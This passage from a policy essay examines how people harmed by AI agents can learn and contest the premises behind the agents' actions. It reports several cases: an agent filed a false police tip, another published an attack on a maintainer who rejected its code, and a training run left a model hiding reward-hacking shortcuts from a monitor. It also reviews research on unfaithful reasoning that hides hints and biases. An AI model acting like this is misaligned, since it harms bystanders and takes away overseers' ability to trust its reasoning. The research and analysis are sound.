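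Anthropic noted that the page did not describe a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model also asked the police to get in touch but left no name or contact details, Stan writes in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model probably assumed that the form was practice material, or that it could do whatever nobody had forbidden. It may instead have understood that the form was real and considered a tip harmless because a tip destroys nothing. Its actions are consistent with all three explanations.

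Under any of these interpretations, the key premise was that this was an exercise, and a detective could not have known that from reading the tip. He would have seen a claim that someone was on the street that night. With no witness to call, he could neither confirm the claim nor safely dismiss it.

No detective read it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They did not explain why it had been marked as spam. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and that police officials met Anthropic's representatives.

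Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of what happened, but in large part because the tip was labeled as spam. Suppose the model had made the tip more convincing by adding that the man it claimed to have seen works at the corner shop, and the tip had reached a detective. The shopkeeper might have had to account for his movements on a night years ago, without learning who had accused him or that nobody had seen him.

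In another case Stan mentions, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, and the department processed none of them. In separate security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

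### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the software faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was open only to human contributors, as PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him, according to Willison (2026).

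The agent had looked into Shambaugh's coding history and personal information. *When Bots Byte Back* summarizes its post as accusing him of discrimination, insecurity and "ego-driven gatekeeping". So the agent had inferred that he rejected the code because he felt threatened by an AI. Like Uber's fraud software, it inferred a motive from an ordinary event.

Shambaugh was better informed than almost anyone in the earlier cases. He learned of the post immediately, and it stated both its premise and the supposed evidence. He also had a good answer, since the rule about human contributors explained the rejection without reference to his feelings. But he didn't know who could take the post down. He could reply to the agent on GitHub, the site where it had submitted the code, but no named person had taken responsibility for it.

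Shambaugh answered on his own blog instead, and the story spread widely. That helped, but in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. Most people have no blog that reporters read, so a blog reply would do little for them.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see if it could contribute to scientific software. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

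Shambaugh also worried about who might find the post later. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he hoped that a person who searched for his name would ask him about it or look up the discussion on GitHub, but he was less sure what another agent would do. An employer's screening agent might read the post and store "hostile to colleagues" in his profile. The original premise would then be two steps removed, and he might see only a rejection.

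A second AI error about Shambaugh that month had a quicker remedy. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to him several sentences he never wrote. He suspected that the writers had asked a chatbot for quotations from his blog, which blocks such tools, and that the chatbot had made some up. He asked Ars Technica for a correction, and it admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The agent's post may have been more damaging, but Ars Technica had editors and a reputation to protect.

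### Why the existing rights miss them

The duties in the laws from the earlier cases arise from some event between a person and an organisation. CK wanted a phone contract, Uber's drivers had accounts, and Kistler had applied for a job. An organisation in that position knows whom it has turned down and where to send a notice. MJ Rathbun's operator had made no such decision about Shambaugh, who had turned down the agent.

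Article 22 of the GDPR is a poor fit for the same reason. Publishing a low opinion of someone, or passing a rumour to the police, may do serious harm, but it is hard to describe as a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. If the police later made such a decision, an officer would make it rather than the agent. People can use the GDPR's right of access without having signed a contract or applied for anything, but only if they know which organisation to ask.

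Article 14 of the GDPR looks more promising. It applies when an organisation or person gets someone's data from elsewhere, and it requires them to tell that individual who they are, how to reach them, why they are using the data and where it came from. They must do so within a month, or when they first disclose the data to someone else if that is sooner. In *Másdi* (2024), the Court of Justice treated the article as also covering data that an organisation generates itself. It could therefore cover a conclusion such as "he is insecure".

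Both incidents probably fall outside the GDPR's territorial scope. If they had happened in Germany, the agent's operator would have had to give Shambaugh a name and a contact address by the time the post went up, which Shambaugh did not have. The operator could not easily call the agent a private hobby, because the Court held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption for household activities does not cover publishing personal data to the whole internet. The exemptions for journalism and free expression might offer a better defence.

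But an operator who wants to stay anonymous can ignore Article 14. Shambaugh could complain to a regulator, but the regulator would have to find the operator before it could order anything. The article works best against organisations whose identity is already known.

It would do almost nothing in the case of the police tip, because the tip identified no living person and so nobody had a right to be told about it. If the tip had identified the shopkeeper, Anthropic would have had to inform him when the model sent it, but no employee knew then that the tip existed. Police in the EU can also withhold information from a suspect to protect an investigation.

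Defamation law does not depend on an earlier relationship either. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that someone published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion has no automatic protection if it implies a fact that a claimant can prove false.

Shambaugh would find it difficult to prove that he is not insecure. A court might well treat the post as speculation about motives, especially as readers could look up the discussion and judge for themselves. Any invented facts in the post would give him a stronger claim. He would also have to show that the operator was at fault, which is harder if the operator never read the post before the agent published it. The six days afterwards might help him, because an operator who knows about a false accusation and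 leaves the agent running has a weaker excuse.

He would first have to find someone to sue. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from the companies that hosted the material. Following the New Jersey case *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), many courts require some evidence for the claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. This requirement sensibly protects critics and whistleblowers, but the whole process is a lot of work for a volunteer who wants a blog post corrected.

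A defamation claim over the false tip would fail because the tip named nobody and no investigator read it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The imaginary shopkeeper would have a better case if detectives had believed the tip, but he would need to know what it said.

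### Tying an agent to its operator

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggests that each running instance of an AI system could carry its own identifier, with information attached for the people and systems that interact with it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, discusses binding an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company.

MJ Rathbun already had an identifier of sorts, because it used one account and one blog throughout, but the link from that name to a person was missing. That link need not be public. Anyone can write down a car's number plate, while the authorities keep the owner's name and release it for good reason. A registry of agents could similarly pass complaints to the operator straight away but reveal who the operator is only to a court, for example. This would preserve some anonymity for people with legitimate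 reasons to want it.

It is less clear who would make operators register. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the account, the operator switched between models from several companies so that none could see everything the agent was doing. Any one of those companies could perhaps have identified a customer, but it might have seen only a harmless part of the work. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no such company to identify them.

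Websites are probably in a better position to insist. GitHub could require agents to have a registered operator before they submit code. But an agent could avoid the rule by posing as a person, so GitHub would have to ask people to prove they are human. Every user would then lose some privacy so that GitHub could catch a small number of agents.

The police website had a simpler problem, because Anthropic had no reason to hide its identity. Some companies' agents already sign their web requests cryptographically so sites can check where a visit came from. A signature on the July submission could have let the site block it, or label it as coming from an AI company, that same night.

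The identifier should lead to whoever ran the agent, not only to the company that made the model. In the British security tests, the UK AI Security Institute was running a model made by Anthropic. If a stranger had written to Anthropic, the company would have had to ask the institute what the agent had been doing.

### A contact route for each action

An identifier helps a court or a regulator more than it helps someone who wants a mistake fixed by Friday. A contact route is more direct. The operator could add a line like this to everything an agent sends or publishes:

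> An AI agent wrote this. To dispute it, write to the address below and quote action 4821.

The address could forward messages without revealing the operator's name. Shambaugh could have quoted the action number and sent the rule about human contributors. In Philadelphia, a line like this would have supplied the contact details that the tip lacked, and the police would have known immediately that their witness was a program.

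Someone must read the complaints and be able to act on them. If the agent handles its own complaints, it may defend its premise or apologise without removing anything. MJ Rathbun posted an apology and went on submitting code to other projects. An operator might also receive hundreds of frivolous complaints, and some people would use the address to try to get accurate criticism removed. A reasonable minimum might be for a human to look at any complaint that identifies a specific statement and offers evidence against it.

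If the operator doesn't answer, the company hosting the material is often the only one left to ask. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to decide on those reports. People can do this even when they don't know who the operator is, but a host has less basis than the operator for judging whether an accusation is true, and an unfair guess about someone's motives may not be illegal.

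### Telling people, and finding out what to tell them

None of this helps people who don't know that an agent has acted, so the operator has to contact them first. After Anthropic's report in October, US officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Stan. It is not obvious who "affected parties" includes. Anthropic told the police and the other agencies involved. The victim's family might also count, though hearing about a fake tip that no detective read could upset them for little benefit. The shopkeeper would have a much stronger claim to be told, since he would have something to rebut.

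Public reports are a weak substitute. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot recognise their own case. The police also have not said which murder the tip concerned.

A notification deadline would also have made less difference than the police's complaint suggests, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours from when they become aware of a data breach to report it to the regulator. A similar rule for agents would have required Anthropic to contact the police by 1 October. Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, so the rule would have shortened the 81-day delay by six days.

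Finding such actions requires logs and a way to search them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The scan had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further incidents as serious as those four.

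If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after a month, it would have had little chance of finding the January case. But even a search of this size finds only what the operator thinks to look for. The company published these results on 9 September and didn't discover the police tip until 28 September. The people affected by an agent's action know what happened to them but can't search the logs. With an action number, they could tell the operator which transcript to check. If the police had noticed the odd submission in July and sent Anthropic its number, an employee could have looked up one transcript.

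Keeping logs for a long time also creates privacy risks. The logs of an agent that handles someone's email contain that person's correspondence and their friends' secrets, which makes them a target for thieves. Operators could keep full records of actions that affect outsiders, including the premises behind those actions, and delete the rest sooner. Even so, a stranger can't use a log on a private operator's own machine unless the operator cooperates or a court can find the operator.

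### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework recommends giving an agent its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it, and limiting the tools and data it can use. It also recommends monitoring agents and having a person approve significant steps, such as those that are hard to undo.

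The advice on approval would have helped most in the Philadelphia case. An employee who saw "submit a witness statement to the police" on a list of pending actions would surely have refused, and the tip would never have been sent. Requiring approval for every form would make an agent tiresome to use, but a rule could require it only for messages that make claims about other people or go to public authorities. Approval works less well if the employee sees only "submit form", just as Uber's reviewers needed to see more than "suspected fraud".

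The framework offers strangers less help after something has gone wrong. Its transparency advice mainly covers users, who should know what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Opening that contact point to anyone the agent writes to or about would be a small change for a company that already has one. That change would not have affected MJ Rathbun's operator, an anonymous individual with a virtual machine who had no obligation to follow guidance from Singapore.

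## Experiments on whether a model reveals what it assumed

An operator has to find out what its agent assumed before it can tell anyone. The letting agency would probably start with the reasoning text that its agent wrote before refusing the applicant. If that text contains the line "two employers since April, so a recent job change", the agency could copy it into the refusal email. The line would help the applicant only if it is a faithful explanation, meaning one that names what produced the refusal. If the agent turned her down because of maternity pay, she could disprove the job change and still not get the flat.

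### The hint experiment

The usual test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model switches to D, they conclude that the hint changed its answer. They set aside the cases where it stays with B or picks something else.
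4. They check how often the reasoning text for the switched answers acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. Because the researchers planted the hint, they have good grounds for saying what changed the answer, whereas an operator looking at one ordinary refusal does not.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They attributed answers to authority figures, or arranged worked examples so that the positions of the correct answers formed a pattern. The models followed these cues but never mentioned them in their explanations.

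In 2025 Anthropic ran the experiment on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. Its study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so readers can't treat length as a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates modestly before the gains levelled off.

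Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the least open model to 89.9% for the most open, and a model's size made little difference. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

| What the hint told the model | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
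|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that looked like cheating most often and ordinary social pressure least often. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may tend to mention what seems out of place. If so, the tenancy applicant is at a disadvantage, because a model would probably not mention an assumption as ordinary as "a new company name means a new job".

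The absolute rates depend heavily on method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, and Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 answers raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. An operator can't use any of these numbers as a measure of its own agent's faithfulness.

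Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so Young's suggestion that they systematically suppress the acknowledgement seems too strong. The consequence for an affected person could still be much the same. If an agency lets its agent write the refusal email, the premise may be in the agency's logs but missing from the email the applicant receives.

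### Inferences from documents

All the text hints in Young's experiment state an answer outright, whereas the letting agent worked out from the applicant's payslips that she had changed jobs.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested a situation closer to this one on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked questions on which people's outlooks differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave the models evidence of the user's outlook. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the outlook. It appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output. The researchers then checked whether the answer sided with the user and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it that way.

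All 15 models recorded that decision in their reasoning most often when the user's message contained a summary, and least often when a tool returned raw material. Payslips that an agent opens itself are this kind of raw material.

When the researchers showed 11 of the models the material alone and asked which outlook it suggested, every model was right more than 80% of the time, so the models had not simply misunderstood the emails. The difference between summaries and raw material also remained when the researchers compared only cases that the models had rated about equally clear.

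Gema and colleagues calculate how often a model silently follows the user's outlook by multiplying the share of answers that follow it by the share of those answers whose reasoning doesn't record the decision. If half the answers follow the outlook and the reasoning records this in 40% of them, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Every model silently followed the outlook more often when the evidence came from tools than when it was in the user's message, by between 3 and 21 percentage points.

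Another of their tests suggests how much a reviewer would gain from seeing the reasoning text. A separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and judged whether each answer had adapted to the user. With the reasoning included, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reasoning improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the evidence came from a tool. A weaker reviewing model gained a little from the reasoning in every condition.

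These models were adapting to the person they were talking to, which is different from judging an applicant. The test is also stricter than counting mentions, because reasoning that mentions the emails but doesn't state a decision to follow them counts as silent. Even so, the pattern held on all 15 models and suggests that reasoning text may be least informative about the kind of premise that agents draw from files.

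### A loan decision that turned on an unmentioned sentence

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that affected models' decisions about people but usually went unmentioned in the models' reasoning. Seven models decided on loans, job interviews and university places. For each task, another model proposed factors that might matter, such as religion, and for each factor wrote two versions of every application that differed only in that respect. If a factor had no effect, switching versions should flip decisions in one direction about as often as in the other. The researchers reported a factor when the flips clearly favoured one direction and the model's reasoning had cited the factor in no more than 30% of the flips.

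Two loan applications had identical finances but differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than people of majority ones. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model cited religion in 12.4% of its responses.

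The rejected applicant would have had nothing to correct, because the ratio on file was accurate. A helpful lender might have advised him to pay off some debt and apply again, even though another applicant with the same debts had just received a loan.

An effect of this size leaves most decisions unchanged, and the models mentioned many other factors that influenced them, such as how near a job candidate lived. Some unmentioned factors are also legitimate. But the experimenters didn't plant a hint or tell the models to hide anything, so the study is better evidence than the hint experiments about what an ordinary lender's explanations might leave out.

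A model that mentions more factors would not necessarily solve the problem. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok would note such details and call them irrelevant. A rejected applicant who read this would reasonably wonder why the lender's software had mentioned her ethnicity, and she couldn't tell from the remark whether her ethnicity had affected the decision.

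### When a model needs the text

Defenders of reasoning text reasonably reply that a model in the hint experiments can accept a professor's answer in one step, without writing anything down. On a hard problem, the model may need to write out intermediate results to reach the answer. Researchers call such text load-bearing, and its reader should at least see those results.

The evidence partly supports this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they carry through to what the model writes next, and finds that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looks for individual reasoning steps that affect the answer. In its sample of 100 questions, 58% of responses contained at least one such step without a hint, but only 15% did when a hint supplied an answer.

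In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave models an irrelevant fact that could sway a choice, such as that an airline's parent company had underpaid its staff. A monitoring model that read the reasoning and knew what to look for detected the influence in 12% of the choices that changed. When the researchers instead split the fact into a chain of clues that the model had to piece together, detection rose to 51%, so even a monitor that knew what to look for missed about half.

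Outright rationalisation also seems much rarer when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked pairs of questions that can't both have the answer "yes", such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and looked for models that justified the same answer to both. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Anthropic had found that the same Claude model acknowledged hints only 25% of the time. The figures are compatible because the 0.04% is a share of all question pairs, while the 25% covers only answers that a hint had changed. The paired questions also can't detect hidden factors that don't lead to contradictory answers.

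How much the reply helps an affected person therefore depends on how hard the inference was. An agent that compares several hundred of a driver's trips with traffic records before accusing him of fraud probably has to write some of that comparison down. An agent can easily notice two company names on six payslips, and it may not need to write anything to infer "unstable income" from them. Even when a model does need its reasoning text, the text may not contain everything that influenced the answer, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out.

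### Google's training run

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The scoring process could see the model's written reasoning, and the run put pressure on that reasoning to stop the model from taking shortcuts. A shortcut means getting a high score without properly doing the task, as when a coding model alters the tests instead of fixing the program.

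The model learned to talk about shortcuts less without taking fewer of them. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

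In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Scoring the reasoning is therefore the most likely reason the model didn't mention shortcuts in the other run.

A lender could easily make the same mistake. Worried about discrimination, it might penalise its agent in training whenever the reasoning mentions an applicant's sex. The mentions would disappear and the compliance report would look better, but the agent might still be inferring sex from first names. Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. Duzan and Stickland added guidance like that a developer might use to keep a model focused on relevant factors. In one set of tasks, detection fell from 16% to 5%, while the irrelevant details kept changing the model's choices.

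An operator that wants to explain its agent's decisions should therefore leave the reasoning text alone and test the decisions for bias. However, the logs will sometimes contain embarrassing sentences, which a rejected applicant's lawyer may quote in court.

### Lists of assumptions and clarifying questions

Instead of hoping that a premise turns up in the reasoning text, an operator could require its agent to list its assumptions before acting. The letting agent's list might read:

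> Pellam Logistics and Norrow Freight are different companies. The applicant therefore changed jobs in April. Income from such a new job is unstable.

Someone can check a list like this before the refusal goes out, and the operator's software can hold the email until they do. But the agent might leave out the premise that mattered. Gema and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind, telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference in silent use between tool results and user messages on seven of the 15 models and widened it on four.

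On four of the seven models, the narrowing came mostly from an increase in silent use of what was in the user's message, which is not an improvement. The instruction worked roughly as intended on GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models, where silent use of tool results fell. An operator would therefore have to test its instruction on the model it uses, and again when it changes models.

An incomplete list can still help the applicant. If the agency sends her those three assumptions as its grounds, she can refute the first with a certificate, and the other two then fail too. The agency must then either accept her or openly state a new ground, which she can also challenge.

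When someone else knows the answer, the agent can ask instead of assuming, but only if it notices that there is something to ask. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, even the newest models almost always went ahead without asking when a search tool hid the ambiguity from them. The letting agent saw both company names and still might not have asked, because it had an interpretation that seemed to fit.

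It also matters whom the agent asks. Assumption lists and clarifying questions mainly help an agent do what its user wants, and the letting agent's user is the agency. It might ask a member of staff, "Should I treat a job change in April as unstable income?" A busy employee could say yes without questioning whether the job change happened, and the agency would then have a human's approval for a false premise.

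The applicant could have settled the matter in a minute if the agent had asked her, "Your payslips name two employers. Did you change jobs in April?" Operators could ask the affected person whenever a premise concerns a fact she knows and can document. Asking works less well for suspected fraud, since a dishonest driver will also claim the bridge was closed, though the operator can check that. It doesn't work for a premise such as "she is unreliable", which nobody can usefully answer.

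### Reading a model's internal activity

The letting agency may not have the agent's full reasoning text. Anthropic's service returns only a summary of the reasoning for the Claude 4.5 models that Duzan and Stickland tested. Newer models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model reason outside the usual written sequence.

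Researchers can instead look inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has inferred so far. A probe is a small classifier that estimates something from these numbers, such as a person's sex. To build this probe, researchers collect conversations with people whose sex they know and record the model's activations, *h*, for each. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men, where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, they test the probe on conversations it wasn't trained on. If it does well, the activations contain information about a person's sex even when nobody has mentioned it. The same method works for age or income, given suitable examples.

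*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Yida Chen and colleagues, showed such readings to users. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, displayed the chatbot's apparent view of the user's age, gender and education as the conversation went on, with each attribute listed as unknown at the start. One version also let users change that view.

In the user study, the dashboard's readings became steadily more accurate for men but improved comparatively little for women. It often got women's gender or education wrong. The study was small, and the researchers planned to repeat it with a broader group. A woman who sees a wrong reading can say that it is false, but not whether the chatbot misjudged her or the probe misread the chatbot.

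TalkTuner's users saw the model's inferences about themselves and could object during the conversation. A tenancy applicant is not part of the conversation, so the agency would have to run the probes and give the applicant the results. The agency would need access to the model's activations, and companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't generally provide that. It would also need to know which inferences to probe for, and nobody would have thought to build a probe for "changed jobs in April".

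Probing can also intrude on the people it is meant to protect. An agency that ran a probe for sex or pregnancy on every application would create a file of sensitive and sometimes wrong guesses about its applicants to find out whether its agent had made the same guesses.

### Putting the activity into words

Newer methods don't need a separate classifier for each attribute. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. The oracle is typically a copy of the model under study with some extra training, and it receives the activations alongside the question. An investigator could ask it, "What does the model believe about this applicant's employment?" The oracles matched or beat the best existing techniques on tests of how well a method uncovers what a model has learned.

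*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that may fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them. An operator therefore can't conclude that an agent ignored maternity pay just because the oracle didn't mention it. The oracle's stated confidence is little help in judging whether it is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that inside these models, the direction for written confidence is almost unrelated to the direction for being right.

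*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a different method, the natural language autoencoder, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information the second model needs. In tests on three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions were readable and informative, but they also contained false claims about the text the model was reading. More training did not make these claims less frequent.

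An operator could catch some of these errors by checking the file. If a description of the letting agent's activity referred to a second applicant, the agency could see that there wasn't one. A description such as "considers the applicant unreliable" is harder to check, because no document records what the agent considered. Unfortunately, the applicant most needs to know about claims of that kind. For now, these readouts seem more useful for suggesting what an investigator should test than for wording a notice.

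### Whether the action depended on it

Even a perfectly accurate probe showing that the letting agent had taken the applicant for a woman would not show that this affected its decision. The agent had to begin its email with "Dear Ms" or "Dear Mr", so it might have registered her sex for that reason alone. The probe would give the same reading for women the agent accepted. Telling the applicant "our system inferred your sex" would alarm her without telling her whether her sex made any difference.

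A model can represent an attribute without its decision depending on it, so testing for dependence requires an intervention. Researchers can subtract a multiple of the probe's weights from the activations, replacing *h* with *h* − α*w*, so that the model proceeds as though the applicant were a man. If the refusal then becomes an acceptance, this is evidence that the decision depended on her sex. The version of TalkTuner with controls let users try something similar by changing the chatbot's apparent assumptions about them and seeing whether its answers changed.

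Pushing the activations towards "man" may alter several premises at once, because sex correlates with occupation, part-time work and much else in the model's training data. A strong enough push can also disrupt the model's output in general. If a weak push doesn't change the refusal, the agency can't tell whether the applicant's sex was irrelevant or the push was too small.

A model's decision can depend on an inference it doesn't state. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' internal representations of demographic traits drove biases similar to those they found. In their own experiment, they changed the application and compared the decisions, which required no access to the models' internals. A letting agency that rents its model from another company could do the same by running the application again with one employer's name on all six payslips, or without the maternity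 pay.

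## Counterfactual explanations as grounds for a challenge

An operator that compares decisions on two versions of an application can also use the result to explain its decision to the applicant. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a decision to go the other way. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000.

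### Searching for the smallest change

To find one, a program starts from the details on file, *x*, and looks for details *x*′ that are as similar as possible but lead the model *f* to a different result, *y*′. It minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *d* is the distance between the two sets of details. The program raises λ until the model's result is close enough to *y*′. To calculate *d*, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each detail by how much that detail typically varies between people, then add up the results.

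Companies like counterfactual explanations because they can give one without revealing a formula or other customers' data, and customers can understand it without knowing how the model works. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union mentions that this kind of information could be appropriate.

Wachter and colleagues also expected counterfactual explanations to help people contest decisions. Under the GDPR, people can correct wrong data, but an organisation does not have to tell them which of perhaps tens of thousands of records affected a decision. A borrower who learns that her income decided the outcome can start by checking whether the lender recorded it correctly.

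### A true explanation that leaves out the error

Suppose a lender's agent reads an applicant's documents, fills in three values and calculates

score = 3 × years in job + 2 × monthly income in thousands − 4 × missed payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 15. This applicant has been in her job for four years, but she signed a new contract last year when her employer promoted her. The agent treats the date of that contract as her start date.

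| Details used | Years in job | Income | Missed payments | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 1 | 5 | 0 | 13 | Refused |
| With a higher income | 1 | 6 | 0 | 15 | Accepted |
| With another year in the job | 2 | 5 | 0 | 16 | Accepted |
| The true ones | 4 | 5 | 0 | 22 | Accepted |

"With an income of 6 you would have passed" is true and useful as recourse, since she could ask for a pay rise or apply jointly with her husband. But a counterfactual explanation holds everything else constant, including, in this case, the agent's mistake about her job. She would probably conclude that the lender wants people who earn more, when she would have passed the lender's own formula comfortably if the agent had got her job right.

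The explanation "With two years in your job you would have passed" is equally true. She would see at once from it that something was wrong, because she has been in her job for four years.

Which explanation the applicant receives depends on how the program calculates distance. Suppose income typically varies by 2 between applicants and time in the job by one year. Raising her income by 1 then counts as a change of 0.5 and adding a year in the job counts as 1, so the program reports the smaller change, her income. If time in the job typically varies by four years, adding a year counts as only 0.25, and the program reports her time in the job instead. Whether she discovers the mistake therefore depends on how much other applicants differ in income and time in the job.

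### What a nearby error proves

Freiesleben and colleagues make the general point formally, by defining several levels at which someone might show that a decision is wrong. Three of them matter here:

- A decision is *normatively contestable* if it is wrong about what the lender ultimately wants to know. If *y* is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for people who would not, refusing someone whose *y* is 1 is wrong in this sense.
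- It is *epistemically contestable* if it is wrong given the person's true details and the risk the lender has chosen to accept. Let *q*(*t*) be the real probability that someone with her true details *t* repays, and τ the pass mark. If *q*(*t*) is above τ but the lender refused her, she can contest the refusal on this ground.
- It is *somewhere contestable* if the model decides wrongly for some set of details within a small distance ε of those on her file.

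A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different applicant who would have received a different decision. If the real and hypothetical applicants ought to get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, so one of the two decisions is contestable. But the model may be wrong about the hypothetical applicant rather than the real one.

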